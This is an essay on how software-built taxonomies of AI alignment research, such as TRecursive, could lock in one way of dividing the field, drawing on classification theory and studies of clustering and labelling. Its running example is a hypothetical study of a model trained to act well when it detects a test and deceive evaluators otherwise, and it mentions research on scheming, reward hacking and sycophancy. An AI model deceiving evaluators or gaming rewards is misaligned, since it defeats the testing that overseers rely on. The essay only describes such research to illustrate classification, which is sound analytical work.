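# How automated taxonomies of alignment problems could entrench particular framings

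## What a taxonomy of research problems does, and what entrenchment means

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers, users or society intend. Developers train modern systems largely by rewarding behaviour, and the behaviour that earns reward can differ from what anyone wanted. For example, a language model that learns from people's ratings of its answers may learn to flatter the raters. Some researchers work on better training signals, others try to interpret a model's internal computations or build tests for dangerous behaviour, and a smaller group works on mathematical theories of agents. "AI safety" is a broader label that usually covers alignment, security and protection against misuse, and many people who map the field use that label.

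AI safety research is growing quickly. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) looked for safety research among the 69,290 papers that ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. It found 34 safety papers from 2020 and 1,282 from 2025, not counting work that appeared only as a preprint or a forum post. Many people are also entering the field, and *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI* mentions 1,300 applicants for a single 2026 fellowship at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Students choosing a topic, funders comparing proposals and reviewers checking whether an idea is new cannot read all of this research.

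A taxonomy is a set of named categories, usually arranged as a tree, for sorting items. A taxonomy of a research field, with papers listed under each heading, is a map of that research. One of the fullest is the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by the research group Arb Research, the third in an annual series. It is a list of lists with some 800 links, meant to help new researchers get oriented and to help everyone look up half-remembered work. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry. They call the result "too long to read", even though it leaves out policy, misuse and a good deal else.

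People drew the early maps of alignment research by hand. Software can now propose the categories, name them and assign papers to them. A machine-made map is one for which software does most of this work. The worry is that such a map, being easy to produce and consult, could make one way of dividing the field hard to abandon. Whether that is plausible depends first on how dividing a field affects the people who use the divisions.

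### One paper, several places

Suppose a team trains a language model to behave well when it detects a test and to pursue a different goal otherwise. The team then shows that a simple statistical probe can detect the model deceiving its evaluators from the numbers the model computes internally. A librarian could file the resulting paper in at least four ways.

| Filed by | Heading | Papers beside it |
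|---|---|---|
| Method | Interpretability | Studies of how models store facts or do arithmetic |
| Threat | Deception by AI systems | Experiments on models that hide their abilities |
| Type of system | Language models | Work on false statements and bias in the same models |
| Social harm | Unreliable product testing | Studies of regulators and buyers who rely on a developer's own tests |

All four are correct. Each uses a different facet, which is one independent respect in which a person can classify an item. The paper is the same in every row, but the papers grouped with it change, so readers are likely to ask different questions about it. Someone who finds it under interpretability will ask whether the probe works for concepts other than deception, while someone who finds it under product testing will ask who trusted the test and what they lost by trusting it.

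Existing taxonomies would classify the paper differently. In the *Shallow review*, it could go under "Lie and deception detectors", a branch of interpretability, or under "AI deception evals" or "AI scheming evals", which are in a separate branch on evaluation. The *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)*, by a postdoctoral researcher at the AI research centre CHAI, lists deceptive alignment as one way in which strong optimisation goes wrong, next to reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task). But it puts "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it, under red-teaming, the search for failures by attack. It says that it is organised by research area rather than by threat or stage of a model's life, and that the amount of detail on a topic mostly reflects how well its author knows it. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI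 Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, sorts papers by the kind of contribution they make. It has categories for research proposals, theoretical arguments and new methods, and the deception paper would presumably count among the methods.

A category is contingent when equally competent classifiers with the same evidence could have defined it differently. By that standard, most headings in these taxonomies are contingent, which doesn't mean anyone made a mistake.

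A set of categories usually reflects a framing, a way of dividing and describing a problem that makes some questions natural and others hard to state. Silva and Oduro treat "AI safety" itself as a framing, and they also had to define it for the language model that sorted the papers in their study. Each paper went into exactly one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Ethics was defined by harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, and safety by misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Silva and Oduro found that 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and they argue that the prevailing idea of safety excludes racial harm. Part of that scarcity must come from the sorting, since a paper mainly about racial discrimination would go to ethics by definition. They are open about this and call the definitions their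 main design decision. The sorting also weakens their argument less than it first seems to, because they are criticizing what the usual definition of safety leaves out.

Every scheme also needs a residual category, an "other" or "unclassified" class for whatever fits nowhere else. The *Shallow review* has several, including "Other interpretability" with 19 entries and "Other evals" with 20. Work in such a category has no name to search for, and it is grouped with other work only because none of it fit elsewhere.

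Reification is treating a category made for convenience as if it were a thing found in the world. It can start with a reasonable choice. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes measuring how alignment papers handle evidence, using a random sample of at least 30 papers from four sub-areas: training on human feedback, red-teaming and safety evaluation, reverse-engineering models' internal mechanisms, and robustness. These sub-areas are a sensible way to draw a sample, but they leave out the mathematical theory of agents. A reader who later quotes the results as the habits of "alignment research" will have mistaken the four sub-areas for the whole field.

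### How categories drop out of sight

The standard account of how this happens is *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999), which studies classification in medicine, nursing and the racial bureaucracy of apartheid South Africa. It defines a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to do some kind of work. Ideally, the system would follow consistent principles, its boxes would never overlap, and everything would have a box. None of the working systems Bowker and Star examined met these conditions, and they doubt that any could.

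Their main claim is that classifications are infrastructure, like plumbing and electrical standards. People rarely notice infrastructure until it breaks, and they forget that someone once made choices about it. The original International Classification of Diseases had about 200 diseases because that was the most that would fit on the large census sheets then in use. Once a scheme is running, such decisions remain in archives or software, where few users will ever look for them.

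Bowker and Star call the process naturalization and explain it as part of becoming a member of a group. Newcomers to a profession learn its categories along with its tools, and feel more at home as both become familiar. The people who can see a category as odd are therefore mostly outsiders, who have the least say in changing it. If their account is right, a student who enters alignment research through a reading list with one week on interpretability and one on evaluation will tend to assume that the subject is naturally divided that way.

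The classifications that disappear from view also express preferences. "Each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another", they write, adding that this is inescapable and not in itself bad. Even the number of categories can favour one group over another. In one health insurer's coding system, doctors wanted many narrow categories so that they could bill for every procedure separately, while administrators and data-entry staff wanted a few broad ones. Outsiders saw only the forms and the codebook, not this disagreement.

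The most worrying mechanism in Bowker and Star's book is convergence, in which people change the world until the description fits it. If clinics record only physical symptoms and offer only physical treatments, illness will look purely physical in their records, which will then seem to confirm the scheme that produced them. Bowker and Star think this process is never complete, because too many people and things are involved, with too many purposes, for any classification to be locked in for all time. A classification could still be very hard to change.

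### Labels and the people who read them

In *Kinds of People*, the philosopher Hacking (2006) describes a "looping effect" that is peculiar to classifying human beings. People learn what category they have been put in and act differently, and the change in them then alters what experts take the category to mean. For example, the first multiple personality patients of the 1970s had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and doctors came to expect the higher number. Hacking insists that a name alone does not produce the loop, which also needs institutions such as clinics and conferences, experts who apply the name, and a body of supposed knowledge that they teach.

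Tsou (2025), in a critical examination of Hacking's account of looping, uses quarks, electrons and sulphur as examples of things that do not change in response to how they are classified, in contrast to the subjects of the human sciences. Most alignment problems look more like sulphur. A flaw in a reward signal is the same whether a reviewer files it under "specification" or "robustness". There is one exception, which arises because language models learn from text, including text about how AI systems behave. The *Shallow review* has a heading, "Hyperstition studies", for research on whether stories about AI shape the conduct of later models. A label such as "scheming" could in principle shape them too, but the heading has only four entries, which are too few to support a strong conclusion.

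The more important loop runs through people, because researchers can read the map that classifies their papers. If a funder announces money for work on deception, the researcher who wrote the probe paper can rewrite the abstract to put deception before interpretability, and next year's map will show that research on deception has grown.

Sociologists use a broader term for this, reactivity. In *Rankings and Reactivity*, a study of media rankings of American law schools, Espeland and Sauder define it as the tendency of people to change their behaviour because someone is evaluating, observing or measuring them. In *Rating the Rankings* (2009), an article on university rankings generally, they report that most educators criticise the methods and resent the influence of the rankings but cannot ignore them, because a change of rank affects applications, alumni opinion and employers' interest.

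The parallel with alignment research is only partial. A ranking puts every school in order, and everyone can see when a school falls. A taxonomy gives no scores, and a paper does not lose by being placed under one heading instead of another. Reactivity should appear only where something scarce, such as grants, jobs or readers, depends on the heading. Whether it does is a factual question about particular funders and institutions, and can't be settled from the general theory.

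### What shared categories are good for

Researchers and funders still need categories. A researcher looking for earlier work on deceptive models needs a term that other people have also used. A funder needs to know what work already exists to tell whether the next grant would fill a gap or pay for the same experiment twice, and can find gaps only by comparing that work with some list of what ought to exist. *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI* is meant to help find bottlenecks and missing pieces, though its author had spent only six to twelve months getting to know the field.

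Bowker and Star are suspicious of classification, but they give one of the better arguments for it. Hospital records used to have no place for much of what nurses do. "We were just thrown in with the cost of the room", one nurse told them. A group at the University of Iowa then worked with nurses in the field to compile a list of 336 nursing interventions, each with a name and a definition. With the list, hospitals could compare nursing work and researchers could study its results. But a manager who can see each task can also supervise it more closely or give it to someone paid less.

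People can also share a category without agreeing on what it means. Bowker and Star call something a "boundary object" if several communities use it but each understands it differently. Their example is a museum's collection of dead birds, which was useful to both amateur bird-watchers and professional biologists, though it meant different things to them. "Deception" may work like this in alignment. Researchers who probe a model's internals and researchers who test its behaviour can disagree about what deception is and still find one another's papers.

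Leaving people to sort things for themselves also has drawbacks. Undergraduates told the organisers of a digital-library project at Illinois that for a term paper they would take any five references, preferably ones they could get without crossing the campus. Without a taxonomy, a newcomer to alignment would probably choose in a similar way, reading whatever their friends were reading.

### When a category counts as entrenched

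A category is entrenched when it could have been drawn differently, it shapes decisions, and it has become hard to abandon.

1. **The category could have been otherwise.** Equally competent classifiers with the same evidence could have drawn it differently.
2. **It changes decisions.** Someone funds, publishes, searches or chooses a problem differently because of it.
3. **Leaving it is costly.** Those who give it up lose money, time, comparability or standing.

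A category has to pass all three parts to count as entrenched. Sulphur changes many decisions and would be very harmful to give up, but it fails the first part because chemists with the same evidence would draw the category again. A folder called "misc." on one person's computer could easily have been drawn differently, but it doesn't constrain anyone. A fashionable label may pass the first two parts but fail the third, if researchers can soon drop it without loss.

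The parts call for different evidence. Comparing maps that competent people made independently is a fair check on the first. The second is harder to check, because a funder who supports everything under a heading may care about the subject and would have supported the same work under any name. The evidence needed is a decision that would have gone the other way if someone had drawn the category differently. Evidence for the third can include political opposition as well as expense. In 1997 the US government decided to let people report more than one race in its official statistics. Bowker and Star cite a low-end estimate of several million dollars for the change, but the fiercest opposition came from civil rights groups, who feared losing distinctions on which policy depended.

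A category that passes the test is not necessarily bad. A shared category is hard to leave largely because it is useful. The more people use it to search, compare work and apply for funding, the more any one of them loses by abandoning it alone. Harm begins when a better division is available but people would lose too much by switching to it. Bowker and Star note that no natural law makes the best standard win, and that timing, marketing or an existing base of users often decides which one does.

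The *Shallow review* passes the first part easily. It may pass the second, since it is meant to help researchers see their options, though this doesn't show that it does. It does not seem to pass the third. The *Shallow review* publishes its data and code and invites corrections, and the website of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* also sorts the same agendas a second way, by a list of problems that it attributes to "one particular view of the field". Twenty-four agendas fall under the difficulty of specifying human values, and six under the tendency of a goal-directed system to resist correction. Anyone who dislikes both arrangements can download the spreadsheet and make another. That would become harder if a funder built its application forms around the headings or universities planned their courses around them, even if neither intended this effect.

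## How software builds a map of alignment research, and where choices enter

Programs that map research mostly follow the same five steps. They collect papers, convert them into a form a computer can compare, put them in groups, name the groups and give each paper a place. Every step involves a choice that competent people could make differently, and language models increasingly make these choices.

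| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Databases and search terms | A corpus, the collection of documents behind the map | Sources, dates, what counts as relevant |
| Represent | Titles and abstracts | A list of numbers for each paper | Which text to use, and which model converts it |
| Group | The numbers | Sets of similar papers | How many groups, or how small one may be |
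| Name | Terms or sample papers from each group | Headings | What the naming model sees, and its instructions |
| Assign | Papers and headings | The finished map | One heading per paper or several, and what to do with misfits |

The table follows the order of clustering, which groups items by similarity or by links such as citations, without categories given in advance. Two other approaches set the categories before sorting. A language model can propose categories and then sort papers into them, or a person can write the categories into a prompt. In both cases, a classifier, a program that assigns items to existing categories, does the sorting. It can skip the conversion into numbers because a language model works directly on the text.

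### Which papers get in

No method of grouping can find a topic whose papers are missing from the corpus. Keyword search is the simplest way to collect papers, but whoever writes the keywords must already know the field's vocabulary. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) rejected it for this reason in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, where they wanted every paper on large language models from 77 computer science conferences. They found that a relevant paper may contain none of the expected words, and that those words keep changing. Instead, they wrote a definition into a prompt and had a small language model apply it to the titles and abstracts of 168,331 papers. The model selected 16,193. This is probably better than a word list, though the selection now depends on the definition and on how one model applies it.

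The boundary is harder to draw for safety because people disagree about what the word covers. Silva and Oduro, whose four classes appeared in the previous section, used two passes. In the first, the model kept any doubtful paper, which produced 3,172 candidates for the safety class. In the second, it discarded papers that mentioned safety only as a side note, which left 2,182. Silva and Oduro then repeated both passes on samples with a model from a different family. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as ethics or safety in 98% of cases, but on whether that concern was central enough in only 85%. Most papers pass the second test, so chance would produce much of that 85% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46.

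That figure probably makes the second pass look worse than it was. Another measure, less sensitive to lopsided data, gave 0.79, and a human reviewer sided with the original model in 29 of 34 disagreements. Still, almost a third of the safety candidates dropped out at the step where the models agreed least. Agreement between two models with the same prompt shows only that they apply a definition the same way. When Silva and Oduro compared their results with another study of overlapping conferences, their safety class was narrower because the other study counted robustness and explainability as safety.

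### Grouping papers by similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text, such that similar texts get similar numbers. To compare two papers, a program commonly takes the cosine of the angle between their lists *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. This single number has to represent every way two papers can be alike. The imaginary paper from the previous section, which used a probe to detect a deceptive model, resembles interpretability papers in its method and evaluation papers in the threat it studies. Its position will probably depend on whether interpretability or evaluation vocabulary fills more of the abstract. Some newer systems try to avoid this by having a language model summarize each paper's aim, method and data separately, so that the program can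 compare papers in one respect at a time.

Once the papers have positions, someone has to decide how finely to divide them. Xia and colleagues used a procedure that starts with each paper in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. They set it to stop when 50 groups, or topics, remained, but stopping at 30 or 100 would have been as defensible for their 16,193 papers.

Other procedures look for dense regions and require the user to set a minimum group size instead of the number of groups. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), a study of papers at the machine-learning conference ICLR from 2017 to 2025, set the minimum at 50 papers. It found 113 topics and left 12,102 papers, a third of the total, unassigned as "noise". With that setting, a line of alignment research with 40 papers could not have become a topic, however distinct it was.

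*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) maps a corpus of 497 alignment papers with an older technique. It counts words and two-word phrases, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and calculates how strongly each abstract belongs to each of a number of topics set beforehand. It then assigns each paper only to its highest-scoring topic, so a paper that scored 0.41 on one topic and 0.39 on another would belong entirely to the first. The project's human annotators, by contrast, could give a paper several labels for what it proposed aligning AI with, and they marked 69 papers as "underspecified".

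Clusters can partly match human categories without reproducing them. For *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on bias in AI, people sorted the papers into five domains by hand, and a clustering program then found four groups. Researchers often compare such results with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how many pairs of papers are together in both classifications or apart in both. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. *Whose fairness?* reports 0.53 and treats this as support for the hand-made domains. The support is partial because, although about 87% of the health papers fell in one cluster, most papers on language models were split between two. The study also chose among three embedding models by a score that seems to measure how well the hand-made domains separate, which would tilt the comparison towards agreement.

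### What a language model adds when it names a group

A cluster has no name until someone supplies one. The traditional method lists the terms that are frequent in the cluster and rare elsewhere. It labeled one group of physics papers "Standard model, higgs, lhc" plus seven more terms. Given the same terms, ChatGPT called the group "Particle physics".

Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* that "particle" was not among the terms. The name came from what the model had learned about how people already divide physics. They encourage this in their prompt, which reads "The label should resemble something that is already present in existing ontologies", where an ontology is an established scheme of categories. This is sensible because readers understand familiar headings, but it also makes new work more likely to be given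 an old name. For example, a cluster of papers on catching deceptive models could be labelled "Interpretability" because that is the nearest heading the model has learned.

Murray and colleagues tested which parts of a prompt affect the labels that language models give to clusters of papers, using 15,000 papers from each of four fields. Their full prompt contained a cluster's 12 most distinctive terms, its three most common journals or conferences, and the titles of its three most cited papers. Leaving out the journals and conferences hardly changed the labels. Using only the titles changed them most and made more of them vague, because the most cited papers were often untypical of their cluster. In one cancer cluster, cardiology terms were common in the papers but missing from the most cited ones. Switching between OpenAI models made a smaller difference. The newest of those models dates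 from November 2024, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well current models would do.

Other systems give the naming model different evidence. *Real Deep Research for AI, Robotics and Beyond* (2025) takes a random sample of 50 papers from each cluster and asks for one short description of them all. *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2026) has a model suggest several labels and ranks them by how close they are to the cluster's centre, normally the average of its papers' embeddings. The top-ranked label therefore suits a typical paper, and papers at the edge of the cluster have little effect on it.

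The labels seem to identify their clusters. Murray and colleagues showed annotators a cluster's main journals and papers with four labels, one correct and three from other clusters in the same field. They repeated the test with the older style of label, a string of terms.

| Field | Correct with strings of terms | Correct with the model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plant biology | 70% | 78% |
| Cancer research | 90% | 82% |
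| Artificial intelligence | 92% | 90% |
| Applied and developmental psychology | 94% | 82% |

Each field had 50 clusters, and the annotators had co-written the study. They reported that strings of terms took longer and that they mostly solved them by matching words. The test was not designed to show which of two accurate names is better. For a cluster of papers like the one about the deception probe, annotators would probably choose either "Interpretability" or "Detecting deception" over three labels from unrelated clusters, but the two names would attract different readers.

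### Categories written into the prompt

When a person fixes the categories in advance, their definitions shape the results in ways that are easy to miss. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared what five AI companies and six American universities published on safety and reliability between January 2020 and March 2025. The study started with 9,439 papers on generative AI, most of them from the open database OpenAlex. Filtering for words such as "alignment", "bias" and "privacy" removed about half, and a language model narrowed the rest to 1,178. OpenAI's o3-mini then read each title and abstract, put the paper into exactly one of eight categories and gave a reason.

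The categories were testing and evaluation, alignment, post-deployment risks and model traits, ethics and bias, multi-agent safety, interpretability, privacy and security, and policy. They mix different kinds of category, since interpretability is a method, bias is a harm, and multi-agent safety concerns a type of system. The paper about the deception probe would fit both interpretability and alignment, but o3-mini could assign it to only one.

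The definitions also settled some disputed questions before o3-mini sorted any papers. The alignment category has "pre-deployment" in its name and covers deception, power-seeking and reward hacking. Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, falls under post-deployment risks, along with persuasion and addictiveness. Many alignment researchers would object, since sycophancy can come from training on people's ratings. In practice, o3-mini put several papers on sycophancy and persuasion under alignment or elsewhere, and Strauss and colleagues listed them separately.

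This bears on their main finding, that companies concentrate on alignment and testing before release and neglect what happens afterwards. Each sycophancy paper classified as alignment makes the neglect look greater. The finding probably holds, because only a few papers seem to be involved and a separate keyword search, which did not use the eight categories, gave a similar result. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. But the researchers applied their own distinction between work done before release and work done after it.

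One clear advantage of fixed categories is that they can include topics with almost no papers. Silva and Oduro sorted the papers in their safety class under 19 headings and found 761 on interpretability, 14 on scheming and deception, two on control (keeping an untrusted model from doing damage) and one on biological risk. Clustering would never have produced a heading for one paper. A funder looking for neglected problems needs such headings, but someone has to think of them first. Silva and Oduro adapted theirs from published research agendas, including one by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

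### TRecursive, a tree proposed by language models

A language model can also propose the categories itself, and the result depends a good deal on the model. In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) gave recent models the papers behind 72 published surveys and asked them to organize each set. The human-written taxonomies had 14 categories on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 11 and GPT-5.6-sol produced 28 from the same papers.

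TRecursive is a public website that applies this approach to AI safety. Its developer collected about 3,200 papers from the preprint server arXiv by searching for the names of safety subtopics, added results from the search engine Exa, and used a language model to remove off-topic papers. The developer acknowledges that the choice of keywords probably biased the collection. Searching by subtopic also required a rough taxonomy of the field before the software produced its own.

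The program then worked downwards from "AI safety":

1. One language model proposes a set of categories.
2. A second model sorts a sample of papers into them, choosing every category that applies.
3. The program scores the proposal and returns the results to the first model, which revises it. Most topics went through at most six rounds.
4. The program takes the proposal with the highest score, and the second model sorts all the papers, this time choosing only one category for each.
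5. The program repeats the process inside each category until the categories are small enough.

This produced 515 topics, about one for every six papers. Papers that give an overview of a whole topic stay at that topic's level. Finally, the program compares embeddings of the topic descriptions and links similar topics in distant parts of the tree. About 30% of topics have at least one of these links, so a reader can sometimes get from a method to a related threat. Each paper still has only one place in the tree, because the links connect topics rather than papers.

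The score is a sum of five measures. In order of importance, they are:

- the share of sampled papers that fit only one category
- the share that fit at least one
- the average helpfulness rating from four language models playing different kinds of user
- whether the program can find an overview paper for each category
- how evenly the papers are spread.

Average scores rose over successive rounds, which shows that the first model could use the feedback to do better on these measures. Whether a higher score means a better map depends on what the measures reward.

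Rewarding proposals that place each paper in only one category favours divisions that rarely overlap, while rewarding even sizes favours splitting large subjects and merging small ones. On Silva and Oduro's figures, a proposal that gave scheming and deception (14 papers) a top-level heading beside interpretability (761 papers) would lose points for uneven sizes. It could gain points by moving the 14 papers into a broader category. Rewarding even sizes is reasonable for a website that people browse, since nobody wants to open a category and find most of the field inside, but the scoring does not reflect whether the small subject matters.

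The measure for overview papers matters more for entrenchment than its fourth place suggests. A topic normally gets an overview only after enough people have worked on it under a common name, so the measure favors established divisions over new ones. The developer switched it off in the deeper parts of the tree, which limits the effect, but the upper levels are the ones most visitors see. The program also rejects any proposal with an empty category, so the tree can't contain a heading for a problem that nothing in the corpus addresses.

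TRecursive removes a paper from the corpus if it fits none of the chosen categories. The second measure lowers the score of a proposal that leaves papers out, but some can still be lost at every level. If each division lost 5% of its papers, only about 81% would remain after four levels (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Papers whose subject has no accepted name yet are most at risk. A residual category, like the "Other" headings in the *Shallow review*, would at least show visitors how many papers didn't fit. A program could also treat a large number of unplaced papers as a sign that it needs another category. TRecursive removes these papers instead, which is partly why the remaining ones fit the tree well.

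TRecursive also has no fixed rule for how a subtopic relates to its parent. The model can divide one branch by method and the next by threat, and a visitor has to work out how each branch was divided.

### One hundred papers and two divisions

A constructed example shows how much the first measure can affect the choice of categories. Suppose that a program like TRecursive is comparing two proposed ways to divide 100 alignment papers. The first divides them by method, into interpretability, evaluation, training and theory, and 90 papers fit only one category. The second divides them by threat, into deception, misuse, reward hacking and loss of control, and only 40 papers fit just one. The remaining 60 fit two, because a technique such as reading a model's internal computations can help against several threats.

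Suppose also that each measure runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight *w* that reflects its importance. The score is then

*S* = *w*₁ × single + *w*₂ × placed + *w*₃ × helpful + *w*₄ × overview + *w*₅ × even

If the proposals are equal on the last four measures, the division by method leads by *w*₁ × (0.90 − 0.40), or half of the largest weight in the formula. Since *w*₃ is no larger than *w*₁, helpfulness could outweigh that lead only if the simulated users rated the division by threat more than 0.5 higher. That is over five points on a scale from zero to ten, and few sensible proposals would differ that much.

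None of this shows that dividing by method is more useful. Suppose that 30 of the papers bear on deception. A funder looking for that work would find all 30 under one heading in the division by threat, provided that papers could appear twice, but scattered over several headings in the division by method. An engineer who wants to compare ways of reading a model's internals would find the relevant papers together only in the division by method. The 60 papers overlap because one technique can serve against several dangers, yet this overlap worsens the score.

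The first measure matters because TRecursive ultimately gives each paper only one place. Dividing by threat would therefore leave 60 papers out of a heading that suits them, while dividing by method would leave out only 10. If papers could appear under every heading that fits, this problem would not arise, and most of the argument for the first measure would disappear.

### Grading a new taxonomy by an old one

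TRecursive's score at least doesn't require its tree to resemble an existing one. But researchers who build such programs usually want a test with correct answers, and the obvious source is taxonomies that people have already written.

Lahiri, Hou and Sanyal (2025) describe one of these tests in *TAXOALIGN*. Their benchmark, CS-TaxoBench, contains 460 taxonomies from articles in the journal *ACM Computing Surveys* and another 80 from conference papers. They took each taxonomy from the survey's own headings, leaving out general ones such as "Introduction". A program receives the survey's topic and the papers the survey cites, and has to produce a tree. Their own program, TaxoAlign, extracts relevant passages from the papers, drafts a tree with a model trained on 400 of the human taxonomies, and uses a stronger model to correct the draft.

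Every measure Lahiri and colleagues use compares the generated tree with the human one. One compares the words in the headings, and another compares their meanings. A structural measure in effect divides the number of links in the generated tree by the number in the human tree, and the ideal result is 1. If the survey has 20 headings and the program produces 40, the result is 39/19, or about 2.05. A finer division therefore counts against a program even if readers would prefer it. GPT-4.1 and three human annotators also rated each tree's similarity to the survey's tree from 1 to 5. The annotators gave TaxoAlign 3.17 for structure and 2.62 for content, against 2.17 and 2.25 for AutoSurvey, an earlier program.

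In one of their examples, a survey on generating images of people divides the methods into data-driven, knowledge-guided and hybrid. TaxoAlign divided the subject by training data, by technique (such as changing a person's pose or trying on clothes virtually) and by application. Someone building a virtual fitting room might well prefer TaxoAlign's version, but on this benchmark its differences from the survey can only lower its score.

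The approach makes practical sense because a published survey has been through peer review, so a tree that resembles it is unlikely to be nonsense. Many differences from the survey are also mistakes, and Lahiri and colleagues found repeated branches and invented headings in drafts from the earlier stages of their program. But a tree gets no credit under their measures for dividing the field better than the survey does, and their program both learns from the existing divisions and is graded against them.

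Zhang and colleagues are more cautious about their own 72 reference taxonomies, and write that a difference from the reference is not always an error. When a survey put a paper in several categories, they kept only one, because their measures of grouping require it. They also had two people organize the papers behind ten of the surveys from scratch. On the adjusted Rand index, the models' groupings agreed with the surveys' at 0.36, while the two people agreed with each other at only 0.23. The people's headings were much closer to the surveys' wording than the models' headings were. Although both people knew the field, they were graduate students, so inexperience may explain part of their disagreement. But with only one reference taxonomy per topic, a beginner's confused grouping can score as low as a good alternative to the reference.

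## How much maps of the same research differ

The most direct way to test whether people could have drawn a category differently is to have several competent teams organize the same papers and compare the results. The two graduate students who organized papers for Zhang and colleagues did this on a small scale, and their agreement was only 0.23 on the adjusted Rand index. A much larger experiment in astrophysics also produced scores that look low, though how low they really are depends on how such scores work.

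### Scoring the agreement between two groupings

The adjusted Rand index compares two groupings by counting pairs of papers. Suppose one team sorts six papers into two groups, {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, and another sorts them into three, {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}. Of the 15 possible pairs, the first team puts six together and the second puts three together. Only two pairs, 1–2 and 5–6, are together in both groupings.

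Some pairs would match by luck. If someone shuffled the papers and kept the group sizes the same, the expected number of shared pairs would be 6 × 3 / 15 = 1.2. For the maximum, the index uses the average of the two teams' totals, (6 + 3) / 2 = 4.5. The score is then

(shared − expected) / (maximum − expected) = (2 − 1.2) / (4.5 − 1.2) ≈ 0.24

The correction for chance makes a big difference. Both teams also kept the same eight pairs apart, so on a simple count they would agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, or 67%.

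A low score on the index can also result from one team dividing the papers more finely, not only from disagreement about which papers belong together. A group of three can contain only one complete pair from the other team's grouping, so these group sizes allow at most two shared pairs, and the two teams could have scored no higher than 0.24. This effect may partly explain the students' 0.23.

Researchers sometimes use the index to make a map as well as to check one. *An Analysis of the Abstracts Presented at the Annual Meetings*, a study of neuroscience research, compared different numbers of clusters and settled on 10, because those clusters agreed best with eight themes the Society for Neuroscience already used. That probably made the clusters easier for members to recognize, but the agreement is not independent support for the themes, because the researchers had selected for it.

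### Eight maps of the same astrophysics papers

*Comparison of topic extraction approaches and their results* (Velden, Boyack and colleagues, 2017) compares eight maps of 111,616 papers that 59 astrophysics journals published between 2003 and 2010. The teams that made the maps had met at workshops for several years, and each used a method it knew well. The methods depended on who took part, so they aren't a representative sample of what is possible.

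Three of the maps linked papers that cite one another. One linked papers that share references, and another used both shared references and shared vocabulary. Two combined many kinds of information about each paper, including its words, authors, journal and references. The last placed the papers on an existing map of about 49 million documents from all of science.

The teams' maps had 11, 13, 22, 22, 31, 32, 111 and 555 topics. The teams had even more freedom than this range shows. One team had made four versions, with 22, 42, 115 and 434 topics, and Velden and colleagues chose the version with 22 because another team's map also had 22. In *Citation-based clustering of publications using CitNetExplorer and VOSviewer*, the team with four versions explains that the right level of detail depends on the purpose of the map and is not a technical matter. A topic in its most detailed version can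 also overlap with more than one topic in the next, so choosing a coarser map changes some boundaries as well as removing others.

To compare the maps, Velden and colleagues used normalized mutual information instead of the adjusted Rand index:

NMI(*C*, *D*) = MI(*C*, *D*) / H(*C*, *D*)

The top of the fraction measures how much knowing a paper's topic on map *C* reduces uncertainty about its topic on map *D*. The bottom measures the total uncertainty about both topics. The result is 1 for identical maps and 0 when knowing a paper's topic on one map doesn't help predict its topic on the other. The score isn't corrected for chance, but with over 100,000 papers and few topics, chance adds very little. Scores on the two measures are not interchangeable.

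Seven of the maps put each paper in only one topic, which gives 21 pairs of maps to compare. The pairs' scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.63, with a median of 0.36.

Differences in detail explain part of this. The maps with 11 and 555 topics had the lowest score. If each topic in a map of 11 equal topics were split into 50 equal parts, the old and new maps would be fully consistent, yet they would score only log 11 / log 550, or about 0.38. But the maps with 11 and 13 topics scored just 0.33, even though the same team made both with the same clustering algorithm. Their measures of similarity differed, since only the map with 11 topics used vocabulary.

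Some of the other scores point the same way:

| What the two maps shared | What differed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct citations | Algorithm | 0.63 |
| The same mixture of words, authors, journals and references | Algorithm | 0.52 |
| The same algorithm, called Louvain | What counted as similarity | 0.31, 0.33 and 0.36 |

The choice of evidence seems to have mattered more than the choice of algorithm. But one of the citation maps and one of the mixed maps also scored 0.52, and Velden and colleagues were surprised that maps built from such different evidence were so alike.

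The evidence used to build a map can move a whole line of research, as it did with papers on planets around other stars. Astronomers look for these planets by watching stars closely, so their papers often cite work on stars. The map that used only references put the papers mainly in astrophysics. The map that added vocabulary split them between astrophysics and planetary science, apparently because they contain words about planets. Both arrangements are sensible. The imaginary paper about a probe for deceptive models could move in the same way.

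The evidence used to build a map also affected which papers could appear on it. The three maps built from direct citations left out about 9% of the papers because those papers had no citation link to the main body of the literature. The two mixed maps placed many of these papers in one large topic, apparently space missions. Someone with only the citation maps would have had little reason to suspect that this topic existed.

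### When a different map is a mistake

Two maps can also differ because one of them is wrong, which would not make a category contingent.

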